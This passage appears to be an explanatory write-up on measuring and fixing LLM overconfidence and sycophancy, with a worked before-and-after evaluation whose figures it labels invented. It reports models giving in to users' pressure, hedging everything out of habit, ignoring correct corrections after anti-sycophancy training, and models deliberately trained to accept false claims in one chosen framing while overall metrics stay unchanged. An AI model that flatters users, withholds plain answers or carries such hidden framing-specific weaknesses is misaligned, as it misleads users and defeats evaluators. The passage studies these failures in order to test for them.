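Training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 88.6% of the model's wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 70%. After training, 3.9% did. The model still made almost as many mistakes, but its lower stated confidence warned readers that those answers might be wrong. This method needs many questions with known answers, and better calibrated numbers don't guarantee that the wording of ordinary prose will convey the right level of confidence.

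Researchers use faithful calibration to assess how closely the certainty of a model's wording matches an internal measure of its confidence. On the scale in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.82 and 0.83 for two trained 8-billion-parameter models. A model that is internally confident in a wrong answer and states it without hedging can still score well, so faithful calibration doesn't replace ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy.

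An operator who can't retrain a model can rewrite its answers instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) changes the hedges in an answer to match a separate measure of confidence. Its best measure requires the model to answer each question several times, which takes a lot of compute, and the hedges can't be more accurate than that measure. Prompting takes less compute, but prompts meant to make wording more faithful to the model's confidence didn't carry over to the seven reasoning models in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Training a model to reason didn't by itself improve faithfulness either.

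### When a remedy goes too far

#### Hedging everything

A model can avoid false confidence by adding "it depends" to every answer, but then readers can't tell which answers to trust. Phan and colleagues warn that rewarding a model only for even-handed rhetoric pushes it toward this kind of hedging. When they tested Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness with Claude models, the models' rhetoric became more even-handed, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

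Testers can detect habitual hedging by asking easy questions with firmly established answers, which the model should still answer plainly. They can also change the strength of the evidence. For example, if relapse rates are 12% and 20%, "chance could explain the gap" is a fair comment with 100 patients in each group but wrong with 10,000. A model that says it in both cases is hedging out of habit. The AUROC should also fall if the model gives right and wrong answers the same cautious score.

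#### Balancing settled questions

Phan and colleagues train a model with a reward for balance that is highest when a reply falls midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. That target is reasonable for a dispute about values, but a reply midway between accepting and denying that carbon dioxide is the main driver of recent climate change would be false. Phan and colleagues intend the method to leave consensus positions alone, but their two main scores measure balance and helpfulness rather than accuracy. A tester can check accuracy by including factual questions that one political side often gets wrong, and marking the answers right or wrong before scoring their slant.

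#### Ignoring correct corrections

Training a model to resist users' suggestions can also make it resist correct ones. Gupta and colleagues gave their models suggestions on questions the models had answered wrongly on their own. After consistency training, suggestions of the right answer lost about as much influence as suggestions of another wrong answer.

This loss is not necessarily a fault. "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, and a model that can't check whether the user is right can only raise or lower the weight it gives to all such remarks. Ignoring a correction backed by good evidence is harder to excuse. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the two cases separately. When the model had answered correctly, the user pushed a wrong answer without evidence. When the model had answered incorrectly, it received a reference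 note supporting the right answer.

On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure reduced how often it gave in by 32.9 points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected itself when given the note by 53.7 points. This trade-off isn't inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and raised correction by 9.6. Training on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting correction reduced giving in on the fact-checking dataset by 26.4 points and raised correction by 0.9. This combined training worked less well for some other models and datasets.

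Prompts can cause the same problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added system prompts that warned models only about agreeing with the user. The models then also became less likely to accept answers from sources described as reliable, and the two reductions correlated at 0.87 among frontier models. Without such prompts, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from the reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so neither model distinguished well between right and wrong ones.

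*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) proposes training a model with hints that are correct as often as they are wrong, so that following them brings no advantage. The trained model resisted misleading hints and kept its performance when the hints were correct. This doesn't show whether it accepts corrections, since a model that ignored every hint would also keep the right answers it could find alone. To find out, testers need to give it evidence on questions it first gets wrong.

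### A before-and-after evaluation

Suppose the operator of a service that answers questions about medical trials is considering two remedies. One is a cautious prompt that tells the model to stress uncertainty and disregard the user's opinions. The other is neutral restatement, in which an extra model call removes hopes and opinions from the question but keeps any evidence the user supplied.

The operator tests the current service and both remedies on 1,000 questions, each asked in a neutral wording and several persuasive ones. When users make no suggestion, all three versions get the same 600 questions right and the same 400 wrong. The figures in the table are invented.

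| Measure | Current service | Cautious prompt | Neutral restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering effect, in points of slant | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fact coverage | 80% | 66% | 81% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Correct suggestions accepted, with evidence | 80% | 45% | 78% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, without evidence | 30% | 8% | 18% |

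Before seeing the results, the operator should decide how much usefulness the service can lose. Suppose the limits are a loss of 3 points in fact coverage and 10 points in acceptance of correct suggestions. The cautious prompt exceeds both limits, although it has the smallest steering effect and the lowest ECE. Its AUROC of 0.52 suggests that the ECE is low because the model gives nearly every answer the same modest confidence.

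Neutral restatement is the better choice because it stays within both limits and removes more than half of the steering effect. It barely improves calibration, so the operator still needs a separate way to address false confidence.

The operator should also check whether chance could hide a larger loss. With 400 questions, the 95% interval for the change from 80% to 78% runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 4, so even the largest loss in the interval is within the limit. With 100 questions, the loss could be as large as 13 points, so the operator would need more data before deciding.

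The average steering effect can hide a weakness to one wording. De Lima and colleagues deliberately trained models to accept more false claims in one chosen framing, and found settings in which overall accuracy and calibration hardly changed. The operator should therefore report the effect of each wording separately. If the average of 0.5 comes from 0.1 for hopeful questions and 0.9 for questions that cite an authority, restatement has not yet fixed the problem for users who mention what their doctor said.
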